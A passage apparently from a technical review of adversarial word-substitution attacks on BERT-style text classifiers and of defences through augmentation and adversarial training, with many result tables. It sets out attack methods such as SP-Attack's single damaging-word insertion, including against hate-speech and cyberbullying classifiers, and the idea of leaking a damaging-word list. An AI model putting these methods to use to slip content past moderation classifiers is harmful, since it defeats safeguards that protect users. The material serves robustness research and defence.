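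EUBA counts a flip only after confirming it on the classifier, and it treats every untested substitution as a failure. It can therefore only undercount flips, so its estimate of κ is at most the true κ and its estimate of ρ is at least the true ρ. Raising m narrows the gap, and the estimates are exact when there is no stopping rule.

For BERT, brute force gave a ρ of 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR, while EUBA gave 91.5% and 86.4%. If both runs used the same classifiers and sentences, EUBA missed about 7% of the flips on AG News and 16% on MR. This gap may also vary between classifiers, so a difference of a point or two in estimated ρ is weak evidence that one classifier is more robust than another.

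### Words that flip many sentences

In the brute-force results, 95% of the words in BERT's vocabulary can each flip at least 6.5% of the sentences on AG News and at least 12.4% on MR. The top 0.1%, about 20 words, can each flip at least 38.7% on AG News and 49.4% on MR.

Chandler's article reports that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals. This appears to misread the "almost half" figure, which is the share of sentences that one such word can flip. The average κ on MR is 16.2%, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every sentence, they would make up only about 0.6% of all flipping sentence-word pairs.

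On AG News, seven of the ten words with the highest κ relate to technology. "Linux" can flip 49% of the sentences. About a quarter of the dataset is already science and technology news, so if "Linux" only pushes texts towards that class, it flips roughly two-thirds of the rest. "Online" repeatedly changed the classifier's label from business to technology. Xu and colleagues argue that a sports or business story doesn't become a technology story because one word changes to "Linux", and that the classifier has probably learned a superficial correlation. This is convincing for sports, but the true category of a business story about a software company may be less clear.

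On MR, the top ten are mostly negative words such as "never". Of the 1,000 words with the highest κ, 899 are nouns on AG News, while on MR 516 are nouns and 330 are verbs.

Xu and colleagues then tested how much the classifier depends on these words when they occur naturally. For each of the ten, they deleted the word from 1,000 training sentences that contained it. Accuracy hardly changed on AG News. It fell further on MR but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. They also took 1,000 sentences without the word and substituted it for another word at a damaging position, which lowered accuracy sharply on both datasets. The classifier can therefore usually label a sentence correctly without the word, but it gives the word too much weight when an attacker adds it.

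BeamAttack also reused certain words in its successful examples. It introduced "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, perhaps because these words made a post look more factual or more commercial to the classifier. Some of the other words it often introduced, such as "pants", make no sense in context.

### An attack that changes only one word

Xu and colleagues built an attack, SP-Attack, around the words with the highest κ. It takes the top 50 according to EUBA and puts each one at every position in the text, which gives 2,150 candidates for a 43-word news item. It tests candidates in a sampled order until it has found 50 that flip the label or has run out. Among those that flip it, the attack picks the one with the highest value of

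3 × (sentence similarity) − 20 × (perplexity of the new text / perplexity of the original)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text, so the second term penalises awkward sentences.

The next table compares SP-Attack with CLARE, which was the most successful of the three multi-word attacks on every classifier and dataset. None of the classifiers has a defence. Each pair of figures gives CLARE's success rate first and SP-Attack's second.

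| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.4% / 82.7% | 88.1% / 89.9% | 83.9% / 78.7% |
| MR | 90.0% / 93.5% | 89.8% / 73.2% | 89.1% / 85.9% |
| SST-2 | 87.5% / 82.1% | 88.2% / 85.1% | 88.2% / 68.1% |
| Hate speech | 83.6% / 92.1% | 85.9% / 94.2% | 84.9% / 86.1% |

Changing one word can be nearly as effective as changing several. SP-Attack, which changes only one word, had an average success rate of 84%, compared with 87% for CLARE, and did better in five of the twelve cases.

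However, the attacks compared here follow different rules. SP-Attack needs white-box access to compute κ, while CLARE needs only the output probabilities. SP-Attack may also insert a word unrelated to the original, which TextFooler's synonym list would rule out. Under the same rules and with an exhaustive search, an attack that may change several words would always do at least as well as one limited to a single word.

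Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of damaging words and leak it. An outsider would then need only the classifier's labels to attack it. On MR, SP-Attack used 470 queries per text once the list was ready, compared with CLARE's 1,460. If building the list took 12,242 queries for each of 1,000 sentences, SP-Attack would use fewer total queries than CLARE only after about 12,000 texts.

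To check whether the altered texts kept their labels, the researchers sampled 100 texts per dataset on which TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all succeeded. Two online workers judged whether each altered version belonged to a given category, answering "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". The table gives the share of "agree" answers.

| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | SP-Attack | Same answer from both workers |
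|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 82% | 87% | 83.3% |
| MR | 69% | 83% | 93% | 79.0% |

With 200 answers per attack, SP-Attack's five-point lead over CLARE on AG News could easily be due to chance, but its ten-point lead on MR is less likely to be. Similarity ratings were nearly the same for all three attacks, at 3.4 to 3.5 out of 5 on AG News and 3.9 to 4.0 on MR. These small differences mean little because two workers rating the same example differed by about a point on average.

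Multiplying by the success rates gives a rough estimate of valid successes on MR: 87% for SP-Attack, 75% for CLARE and 50% for TextFooler. This assumes the sampled texts are representative, which they may not be, since texts on which all three attacks succeed are probably easier to attack than most.

The attack often preserved the label on film reviews, even though it uses words like "never". Many reviews contain several signs of the writer's opinion, and a misplaced "never" needn't cancel the rest. The attack can also choose the most similar and fluent result from up to 50 flips.

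### How strict the replacement rules are

SP-Attack's success rates apply to an attacker who has considerable freedom in choosing the new word. Changing one word is enough much less often when the attacker must choose from a short list of synonyms.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured this with an exhaustive search instead of a greedy one. They allowed up to five close synonyms at each position and tested every combination of one, two, three or four replacements on 200 randomly chosen test texts. If none of them changed BERT's label for a text, no attack limited to those synonyms and that number of replacements could change it.

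| Words that may change | MR reviews that can be flipped | IMDB reviews that can be flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| up to 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% |
| up to 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% |
| up to 4 | 67.5% | not tested |

Replacing one word with a synonym was enough to change the classifier's prediction for 20% of the MR reviews, compared with single-edit rates of 93.5% for SP-Attack and 59.6% for CLARE. The gap comes mostly from differences in what counts as an acceptable replacement. The studies also trained and tested their classifiers separately, but the gap is too large for that to be the likely explanation.

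Another 47.5% of the MR reviews in the table withstood every replacement of one word with a synonym, but some combination of two, three or four replacements flipped their classification. A defence that blocked only one-word changes would leave these reviews exposed.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical as texts get longer. Certifying an IMDB review against three replacements with BERT took an average of 6,448 seconds, or almost two hours.

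Another approach is to prove that no replacement word can change the label, without trying each one. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, let a word's embedding move anywhere within a certain distance and calculated limits on how far the classifier's output could change. If the distance within which the label can't change covers the whole embedding space, no word in that position can flip it. For some IMDB reviews, they proved that no single-word replacement could change the prediction.

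La Malfa and colleagues' result is a guarantee, whereas EUBA's estimate could have missed a flip. But they obtained it for small convolutional networks with short embeddings. On SST, the sentiment collection from which SST-2 comes, the average safe distance fell from 28% of the width of the embedding space to 0.2% when they lengthened the embeddings from 5 numbers to 100. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, and BERT uses attention, which they left to future work.

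Their examples also suggest that one-word weaknesses can be concentrated in certain texts, which averages such as κ and ρ don't show. In an AG News item that the classifier labelled science and technology with 53% confidence, a search found a damaging replacement for 47 of the 48 words. In another item, labelled with 86% confidence, it found no damaging replacement for any of the 42 words.

### What κ and ρ leave out

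Neither score accounts for whether changing a word changes the review's meaning. In the invented table, "never" flips "The acting is truly wonderful" because the classifier labels "The acting is never wonderful" negative. That label is correct, but the flip still raises the κ of "never" and lowers ρ. It counts the same as the flip of the second review, where the result may be "A never and funny film", which is nonsense but arguably still favourable.

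Even a perfect classifier would therefore score below 100%, and a classifier could raise its ρ by ignoring "never". A classifier that called every review positive would have a ρ of 100%, since ρ covers only correctly classified texts and none of its predictions would change. Clean accuracy would reveal that problem, but it might not reveal that a classifier had become less sensitive to negation.

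Larger models also fail by ignoring words that matter. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed "max" to "min" in programming problems, which reverses the task. Only 54% of the models' answers reflected the change.

The workers' ratings don't show how many of the flips counted in κ are valid, because κ includes every flip and the workers rated only texts that SP-Attack had selected for similarity and fluency. Invalid flips are probably more common on MR, where the top words are mostly negative, than on AG News, where one technology word rarely changes the subject of a story.

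A high ρ can also go with a high attack success rate. The success rate depends on whether a sentence has at least one damaging word, while ρ depends on how many it has. Compare the classifier in the invented table, A, with another one, B:

| Review | Words that flip classifier A | Words that flip classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is truly wonderful | never | never, dull, plastic |
| A charming and funny film | never | never |
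| I enjoyed every minute | dull | none |
| The best thriller this year | plastic | none |

Each word's κ is the same for both classifiers, and both have a ρ of 66.7%. But an attacker who can use any of the three words can flip A's predictions on all four reviews and B's on only two.

With a realistic vocabulary the two measures can diverge much further. If exactly one of 20,000 words could flip each sentence, ρ would be 99.995%, and an attacker who found those words would still succeed every time. In general, if s is the share of sentences that at least one word can flip, then

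1 − ρ ≤ s ≤ |V| × (1 − ρ)

and s can't exceed 1. The lower limit applies when each vulnerable sentence is vulnerable to every word, and the upper limit when each is vulnerable to just one. For BERT on AG News, a ρ of 90.9% guarantees only that s is at least 9.1%. It also means that an average news item has about 1,800 words that could flip it, although many of the results would fail a similarity check.

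Real classifiers show the same divergence. BERT's estimated ρ on test texts was 90.1% for AG News and 76.6% for SST-2, which makes the news classifier look much more robust. Yet SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of the AG News texts and 82.1% of the SST-2 texts.

Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast for changes to several words. They made 5,000 versions of each text by replacing up to a quarter of its words with random synonyms. For 90.7% of the IMDB reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of these versions correctly. Yet their attack found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the reviews it targeted, changing an average of 4.5 words.

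ρ is closer to a measure of resistance to an arbitrary word than to an attacker who picks the word. Retraining could remove thousands of damaging words from each sentence and raise ρ considerably, but if one usable word remained in most of them, the attack success rate would hardly move.

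## Does augmentation without an attacker make classifiers more robust?

Non-adversarial augmentation takes little compute because it needs no search, but the altered texts may not contain the edits an attacker would find. In the experiments below, training on these texts made classifiers much more robust when the edits in them resembled those used in the test. Otherwise it usually made little difference, and sometimes it made classifiers much easier to fool.

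### Ways to make the altered texts

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, introduced a set of rules called easy data augmentation. For each new copy of a training sentence, EDA picks one of four operations at random:

- *Synonym replacement* swaps n random words for random synonyms, leaving stop words alone.
- *Random insertion* takes a random word, again not a stop word, and puts one of its synonyms anywhere in the sentence. It does this n times.
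- *Random swap* exchanges the positions of two words, n times.
- *Random deletion* removes each word with probability α.

EDA makes n = αl changes to a sentence of l words. Wei and Zou recommend an α of 0.05 for small training sets and 0.1 for larger ones. At 0.1, EDA makes one change to a ten-word review and about four to a 43-word news item.

According to *Batch Aggregation* (2025), back-translation (translating text into another language and back) can change sentence structure in ways that EDA can't, but it takes much more computation, and a transformer may represent the resulting copies almost identically.

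Typographical noise imitates typing errors. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses four edits: swapping two adjacent letters within a word, deleting a letter, inserting a letter, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

A defender can also mix two texts. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to do this. TextMix joins two texts end to end, SentMix also shuffles their sentences, and WordMix shuffles all their words.

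The table applies these methods to the invented review.

| Method | Training text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful | positive |
| Synonym replacement | The plot is thin but the acting is truly *marvellous* | positive |
| Random insertion | The plot *performing* is thin but the acting is truly wonderful | positive |
| Random swap | The *acting* is thin but the *plot* is truly wonderful | positive |
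| Random deletion | The plot is thin but the acting is truly | positive |
| Back-translation | The plot is thin, but the acting is *really* wonderful | positive |
| Typographical noise | The plot is thin but the *acitng* is truly *wonderfyl* | positive |
| TextMix | The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful. *The ending is very dull.* | 2/3 positive, 1/3 negative |

In the last row, ten of the 15 words come from a positive review and five from a negative one, so the label is split in the same proportion. Training then minimises

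L = −(2/3) log p(positive) − (1/3) log p(negative)

which is smallest when the classifier gives "positive" a probability of exactly 2/3. With an ordinary label, training pushes the probability towards 1.

Of EDA's four operations, only synonym replacement makes the kind of edit that TextFooler makes. Insertion resembles what BAE and CLARE do, except that the new word is chosen without regard to context. Swaps and deletions train the classifier to cope with scrambled order and missing words, but a deletion can remove the reason for the label, as it does in the table. Typographical noise breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Mixing leaves the words intact but presents conflicting evidence. Covering different kinds of edit matters because, as Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, attackers can edit characters, words or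 whole sentences, and most defences address only one of these levels.

Wei and Zou designed EDA to raise accuracy. Across five tasks, it added an average of 3.0 percentage points for recurrent and convolutional networks trained on 500 texts, and 0.8 points with the full training sets. They expected little benefit for BERT, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) likewise reports only modest gains for BERT from EDA and back-translation, and hardly any in some experiments.

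### Why random edits seldom match an attack

TextFooler flipped the invented review by changing "acting" to "performance" and "wonderful" to "terrific". With α at 0.1, EDA replaces only one word in this review, so it cannot make both changes. With α at 0.2, it replaces two. Five of the review's ten words are not stop words, which gives ten possible pairs to replace. If each word has five synonyms, there are 25 ways to replace each pair, so synonym replacement has a 1 in 250 chance of making both changes. EDA uses synonym replacement for only a quarter of its copies, so the chance per copy is 1 in 1,000.

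The classifier can learn from similar pairs without seeing that exact one. But attacks also tend to introduce words that the classifier has rarely seen. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the words involved in successful attacks occurred in the AG News training set. For TextFooler, the median was 736 occurrences for the original words and 18 for their replacements. For BAE, the medians were 617 and 4. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344. Back-translation tends to produce ordinary wording, so it probably adds few of these rare words.

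Random edits test how a classifier handles a typical change, while an attacker searches for the worst one. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *NL-Augmenter*, and say that their library of 117 text transformations measures average-case performance.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) compares eight text-editing attacks and other methods with ordinary paraphrasing on a decision model called Jev. In all 16 groups of texts, the combined attacks fooled the model more often than paraphrasing did, even after a check that the correct label had stayed the same. Some of this difference comes from extra attempts, because the combined attacks count as successful if any one of them works.

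### Training on noise helps against the same noise

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) investigated why augmentation works better against some kinds of noise than others. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet (another pre-trained transformer) and TextRNN (a recurrent network) on IMDB, Yelp and a set of question pairs, only some of which have the same meaning.

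The eight perturbations were doubled punctuation, typing errors, shuffled words, random capitals, abbreviations such as "wuz" for "was", misplaced spaces, look-alike letters, and "leet" spelling, which turns "quiet" into "qui3t". None of them involves a search or depends on the classifier, so the results concern robustness to noise, not to attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation rests on learnability, meaning how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation. They measured it in three steps:

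1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, that has nothing to do with its content.
2. Perturb each training text labelled 1 with probability p. The perturbation is now the only useful clue to the label.
3. Train a classifier on these labels. Then take the test texts labelled 1 and subtract its accuracy on the clean versions from its accuracy on the perturbed versions.

Suppose the classifier labels 90% of these test texts "1" when they are perturbed and 20% when they are clean. The learnability is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Zhang and colleagues measured learnability at eight values of p between 0.001 and 1 and combined the results into one score, using a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to small values of p.

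The table shows how this score correlates with two other quantities, robustness and the gain from augmentation. Robustness is the change in an ordinary classifier's accuracy when the texts are perturbed, so it is usually negative. The gain from augmentation is the rise in accuracy on perturbed texts after training on perturbed copies. These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

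| Correlation of learnability with | IMDB | Yelp | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | −0.643 | −0.821 | −0.695 |
| Gain from augmentation | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.750 |

Models lost more accuracy on perturbations that were easier to learn to detect, but they also gained more from training on them. On IMDB, leet spelling was the easiest to learn to detect on average, and misplaced spaces were the hardest.

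Part of the second correlation is unsurprising, since noise that barely lowers accuracy leaves little for augmentation to recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown that learnability is the cause. They also tested each augmented classifier on the same kind of noise it had trained on, so the gains may not extend to other edits.

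### Do the gains carry over to other edits?

*Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) tests this directly on a BERT classifier trained on five collections of social media posts. A separate classifier identified the words most indicative of bullying, and a language model replaced them. The researchers did not select replacements by whether they fooled the BERT classifier, so this was also not a searched attack.

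The BERT classifier detected 53.7% of the original bullying posts. Its detection rate fell to between 36% and 44% on posts altered by six versions of the substitution method, and to 49.8% on posts altered by EDA.

Training on EDA copies raised detection of EDA-altered posts by 27 points, but changed detection by less than four points for each of the six substitution methods. Training on replacements from a standard BERT model generalized much better, raising detection by 19.5 points on the same kind of replacement, by 17 to 23 points on the other five substitution methods, and by about 11 points on EDA-altered posts.

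The researchers made copies only of the bullying posts, which raised those posts' share of the training data from 6% to 28%. That increase could by itself lead the classifier to flag more posts, so it may explain part of these gains. It can't explain all of them, because the EDA training used a similar number of copies and barely helped against the other methods.

Augmentation also slightly reduced performance on unaltered posts. The F1 score, which combines the share of bullying posts detected with the share of flagged posts that are bullying, fell from 0.563 to 0.538 with BERT's replacements and to 0.553 with EDA. Scores typically varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so the drop with EDA could be due to chance.

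### Results under searched attacks

The main tests of word-replacement augmentation against searched attacks are a few years old. In a 2023 experiment, researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on four datasets, adding one copy of each training text with 10% of its words replaced. They compared EDA with three new methods. The cognate method replaced words with synonyms and words of similar emotional content, the antonym method used opposites, and the antipode method used opposites and words of contrary emotional content. Each had three versions with different rules on parts of speech.

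They then attacked the classifiers with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives TextFooler's success rate first, then PWWS's. The results are for the second version of each new method, which allows nouns and verbs to replace each other but otherwise requires replacements to have the same part of speech. TREC contains questions sorted by type, and SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences.

| Dataset | No augmentation | EDA | Cognate | Antonym | Antipode |
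|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.1% / 68.2% | 83.7% / 63.0% | 80.8% / 59.1% | 78.7% / 60.9% | 78.1% / 58.9% |
| TREC | 68.9% / 47.8% | 69.8% / 45.9% | 67.9% / 41.1% | 67.2% / 46.6% | 69.6% / 46.4% |
| SUBJ | 75.8% / 64.1% | 76.8% / 64.5% | 78.5% / 64.4% | 74.6% / 61.6% | 78.0% / 63.9% |
| SMS spam | 26.9% / 19.8% | 18.2% / 13.0% | 16.2% / 12.5% | 15.9% / 12.6% | 10.2% / 8.7% |

All four methods helped on SMS spam, where the antipode method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 72.4% to 89.3%. On the other datasets, no method in the table changed TextFooler's success rate by more than three points, and EDA made the classifiers slightly less robust each time. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation in training.

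On AG News, the effect on PWWS was larger, with its success rate falling by five to nine points. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that EDA and the three new methods also use, while TextFooler takes its candidates from word embeddings. Shared vocabulary may explain some of the difference, although the pattern doesn't appear on SUBJ.

Replacing words with their antonyms suits topic classification better than sentiment classification. Changing "many towns" to "few towns" doesn't change the topic of a news item, but changing "wonderful" to "terrible" in a film review would make the review's sentiment label wrong.

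Hauser and colleagues got much larger gains by imitating the attack more closely. During training, they used gradients to select the most important words in each text, up to 40% of its words, excluding stop words. They replaced all of these at once with random neighbours from the embeddings that TextFooler uses, favouring less similar ones. This is a borderline case of augmentation without an attacker, since the gradients come from the classifier, but the procedure never searches for a change that flips the label.

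| Attack | AG News, ordinary BERT | AG News, augmented | Yelp, ordinary BERT | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 52.4% | 90.5% | 29.8% |
| PWWS, restricted | 16.4% | 10.7% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| BERT-Attack, restricted | 20.7% | 18.6% | 49.5% | 16.5% |

The restricted attacks could use only replacements with a word similarity above 0.5. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. On AG News, the procedure did about as well against TextFooler as adding 103,026 of TextFooler's own adversarial examples, which gave an attack success rate of 56.2%. The procedure took five and a half hours instead of 45.

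The augmented classifier trained for 12 passes through the data and the ordinary one for two, so longer training may account for some of the improvement. Many of the blocked examples were also of poor quality. When Hauser and colleagues showed people TextFooler's replacements in context, only 24% of the replacements scored above "somewhat agree" on whether they preserved the meaning. But augmentation still helped under much stricter similarity limits, cutting TextFooler's success rate from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp.

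Neither experiment reports separate success rates for adversarial examples that change one word and those that change several. Hauser and colleagues trained their classifier on texts with many words replaced at once, which may be why it resisted TextFooler so much better than the classifier trained with EDA. But they also used TextFooler's own vocabulary, which could also explain the difference.

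### Mixing texts can help or harm

Harel-Canada and colleagues studied what they call sibylvariant transformations, which change a text's label in a known way. Some reverse the label, as when "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza", and others mix two texts and split the label.

They trained BERT on only ten examples per class, which augmentation expanded thirtyfold, and attacked it with TextFooler and two attacks that change spelling, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. Each attack targeted 100 texts per classifier. By their count, augmentation improved robustness in 12 combinations of dataset and attack, 11 of which involved label-changing transformations.

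That figure makes the label-changing methods look more reliable than they were. For each combination, Harel-Canada and colleagues took the best result from seven label-changing methods but from only two label-preserving ones, so the first group had more chances to succeed. They also counted very small improvements, including a fall in success rate from 40% to 39%.

The next table shows results for a single method, adaptive SentMix, on all six datasets. Adaptive SentMix mixes texts from the classes that the classifier confuses most often. The DBpedia dataset contains descriptions of things such as companies and films, sorted by type.

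| Dataset | Task | Clean accuracy, before → after | TextFooler's success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic | 75.1% → 77.3% | 69% → 60% |
| DBpedia | topic | 95.7% → 96.4% | 92% → 87% |
| Yahoo! Answers | topic | 56.2% → 59.1% | 54% → 48% |
| Amazon reviews | sentiment | 67.3% → 64.2% | 48% → 56% |
| Yelp | sentiment | 74.6% → 76.6% | 48% → 94% |
| IMDB | sentiment | 64.7% → 79.7% | 86% → 95% |

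TextFooler became less successful on all three topic datasets and more successful on all three sentiment datasets. With 100 texts per attack, most of these differences could be due to chance, but the increase on Yelp is far too large to be. The figures imply that accuracy under attack on Yelp fell from about 39% to 5%, even though clean accuracy rose. The other nine methods also made the Yelp classifier easier to fool with all three attacks. Even ordinary label-preserving edits raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 48% to 64%.

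Clean accuracy correlated weakly and negatively with robustness among the sentiment classifiers (−0.28), so higher accuracy did not indicate greater robustness.

Harel-Canada and colleagues do not establish the cause. A classifier trained on 20 reviews may respond so little to individual words that changing them rarely flips its answer. Augmentation would then make it more accurate by making it more sensitive to words, which would also make it easier to attack. Split labels could add to the problem in two-class tasks, because they train the classifier to give probabilities closer to one half, where a smaller change is enough to flip the label.

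### When to expect a benefit

Augmentation without an attacker makes the most sense when the defender can predict the edits. If users misspell words or replace letters with digits, training on the same kind of noise is likely to help, especially if the noise greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy without that training. If the attacker searches for synonyms instead, the augmented texts should replace many words at once with synonyms the attacker is likely to choose.

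A few random edits per sentence are unlikely to do much against TextFooler, although the SMS spam results are an exception. Augmentation is most likely to do harm when an edit makes the label false, or when there are very few original examples and only two classes. Clean accuracy can rise even then, so the defender needs to run a new attack to find out whether the classifier has become easier to fool.

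## What does training on adversarial examples achieve, and against which attacks?

In most of the adversarial data augmentation experiments below, the attack that supplied the training examples succeeded much less often when rerun on the retrained classifier. The success rates of other attacks usually fell less, and some barely fell.

### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which is −log p(y | x) for a text x with the correct label y. Adversarial training adds the loss on an attacked version of the same text. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training set, of

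L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

Here A(θ, x, y) is the altered text the attack finds against a classifier with parameters θ, and α is the weight on the loss for altered texts. Yoo and Qi set α to 1, so both losses count equally.

For the invented review, the classifier gave the original a 0.94 probability of being positive and the altered version 0.38. The losses are 0.06 and 0.97, so the altered version accounts for 94% of the total and has more influence on the next update. If training moved the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.85, the total loss would fall from 1.03 to 0.25, although the classifier would be slightly less sure of the original.

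Since A depends on θ, adversarial examples go out of date as the classifier changes. The simplest procedure attacks a finished classifier once, adds the successful examples to the training set and trains again without updating them. Another procedure, which takes more compute, repeats the attack before every epoch (one pass through the training data), so that the new examples target the weaknesses that remain.

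Researchers working on images often generate new adversarial examples for every mini-batch during training. This is hard with text because the attacks rely on large neural networks, which would have to share a GPU with the classifier. TextFooler's sentence encoder alone can take up 9 gigabytes of memory.

### A2T, step by step

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "attacking to training", to make repeated attacks affordable:

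1. Train the classifier for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts in turn. Keep the successes and skip the failures. Stop when the successes equal 20% of the training set or there are no texts left.
3. Train for one epoch on the original texts and the new adversarial examples together.
4. Throw the adversarial examples away and repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, attacking the updated classifier each time.

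The attack saves time mainly in how it ranks words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the classifier again, which takes 215 runs for an average IMDB review. A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding e_i and adds up the absolute values of its entries:

I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L(θ, x, y)‖₁

A2T gives a word a high score if a small change in its embedding would change the loss a lot. It computes the scores for all the words with one forward and one backward pass through the network. It then replaces words in order of score, using synonyms from the same kind of embeddings that TextFooler uses, and checks sentence similarity with a DistilBERT model that needs a tenth of the memory.

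TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, or 8,760 seconds with the gradient ranking. A2T took 5,988 seconds. Each training epoch aimed for 4,000 adversarial examples, a fifth of the 20,000 reviews in the IMDB training set. At these speeds, generating them would take 6.7 hours per epoch with A2T and 19.2 hours with TextFooler, even if every attempt succeeded.

Later epochs may not meet the 20% target. After training, A2T succeeded on only 12.7% of the IMDB test reviews. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would produce about 2,500 examples. This may be one reason the target mattered little when Yoo and Qi varied it between 0 and 100%, though a target of 20% produced the most robust classifier.

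### Results against A2T and its variant

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three runs for each model. The MR training set had 8,500 reviews, and the Yelp sample had 30,000. SNLI has 550,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

They also built a variant, A2T-MLM, which takes replacement words from a masked language model instead of a synonym list. For comparison, they tried two kinds of non-adversarial augmentation that added about as many texts: back-translation through German, and SSMBA, which masks random words and has a language model fill the gaps.

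The first table shows how often fresh A2T attacks on 1,000 test texts succeeded. Each pair gives BERT first and RoBERTa second.

| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.9% / 34.3% | 20.9% / 18.6% | 25.4% / 19.9% | 53.3% / 48.4% |
| A2T | 12.7% / 12.4% | 13.2% / 12.1% | 11.5% / 7.6% | 15.6% / 8.3% |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5% / 19.5% | 18.9% / 17.1% | 21.0% / 13.0% | 47.2% / 40.3% |
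| SSMBA | 29.5% / 24.0% | 21.1% / 21.8% | 23.3% / 19.3% | 51.0% / 48.7% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% / 28.9% | 19.2% / 18.3% | 24.0% / 16.1% | 48.3% / 48.6% |

Training on A2T's examples cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 83%. The two non-adversarial methods helped much less, and mostly on IMDB. On the small MR dataset, SSMBA raised the attack's success rate against RoBERTa from 18.6% to 21.8%.

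The next table gives the same comparison for the A2T-MLM attack.

| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 76.6% / 81.5% | 37.7% / 40.9% | 47.1% / 53.2% | 77.9% / 78.6% |
| A2T | 61.7% / 69.8% | 33.2% / 38.4% | 42.5% / 45.2% | 76.7% / 76.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 48.3% / 37.0% | 24.7% / 28.5% | 27.9% / 25.8% | 37.1% / 35.2% |
| SSMBA | 59.6% / 57.0% | 36.2% / 43.1% | 44.8% / 47.8% | 76.9% / 78.3% |
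| Back-translation | 68.8% / 74.3% | 36.3% / 41.1% | 46.8% / 43.8% | 77.3% / 79.1% |

In every column of both tables, the attack was least effective against the classifiers trained on its examples. On IMDB, SSMBA protected against A2T-MLM better than A2T training did, even though SSMBA doesn't use the classifier to generate examples. This may be because SSMBA and A2T-MLM both take their words from a masked language model.

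Training on A2T's examples also raised clean accuracy slightly in six of the eight cases, but lowered it by 0.1 and 0.4 points for the two SNLI classifiers. Training on A2T-MLM's examples lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by as much as 3 points for RoBERTa on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that the classifier trains on wrong labels because the masked language model often changes the true label, for example by replacing "good" with "bad".

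### Attacks that played no part in training

Yoo and Qi then ran four published attacks against the same classifiers. Three of them, TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, use greedy search. The fourth, PSO, uses particle swarm optimization and takes its replacement words from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings down into basic units. The table again gives BERT's figure before RoBERTa's.

| Attack | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
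|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | none | 85.0% / 95.2% | 91.6% / 94.4% | 55.9% / 74.5% | 97.5% / 96.7% |
| | A2T | 66.0% / 82.4% | 90.6% / 91.0% | 57.9% / 68.7% | 92.2% / 91.4% |
| | A2T-MLM | 88.2% / 72.9% | 89.0% / 88.6% | 67.7% / 71.7% | 94.1% / 90.8% |
| BAE | none | 60.5% / 65.5% | 52.6% / 56.4% | 37.8% / 44.4% | 76.7% / 75.6% |
| | A2T | 46.7% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 54.7% | 34.4% / 38.0% | 75.9% / 76.0% |
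| | A2T-MLM | 52.4% / 42.3% | 43.8% / 48.3% | 31.3% / 28.7% | 60.9% / 61.2% |
| PWWS | none | 87.5% / 96.6% | 82.1% / 83.8% | 67.9% / 77.9% | 98.5% / 98.2% |
| | A2T | 70.9% / 84.4% | 80.4% / 81.9% | 65.4% / 73.1% | 97.5% / 97.1% |
| | A2T-MLM | 87.1% / 73.5% | 81.3% / 79.8% | 72.2% / 70.7% | 97.5% / 96.5% |
| PSO | none | 43.8% / 34.8% | 81.6% / 88.0% | 40.3% / 35.7% | 92.1% / 90.6% |
| | A2T | 16.5% / 12.9% | 73.2% / 81.6% | 26.4% / 21.6% | 89.1% / 85.3% |
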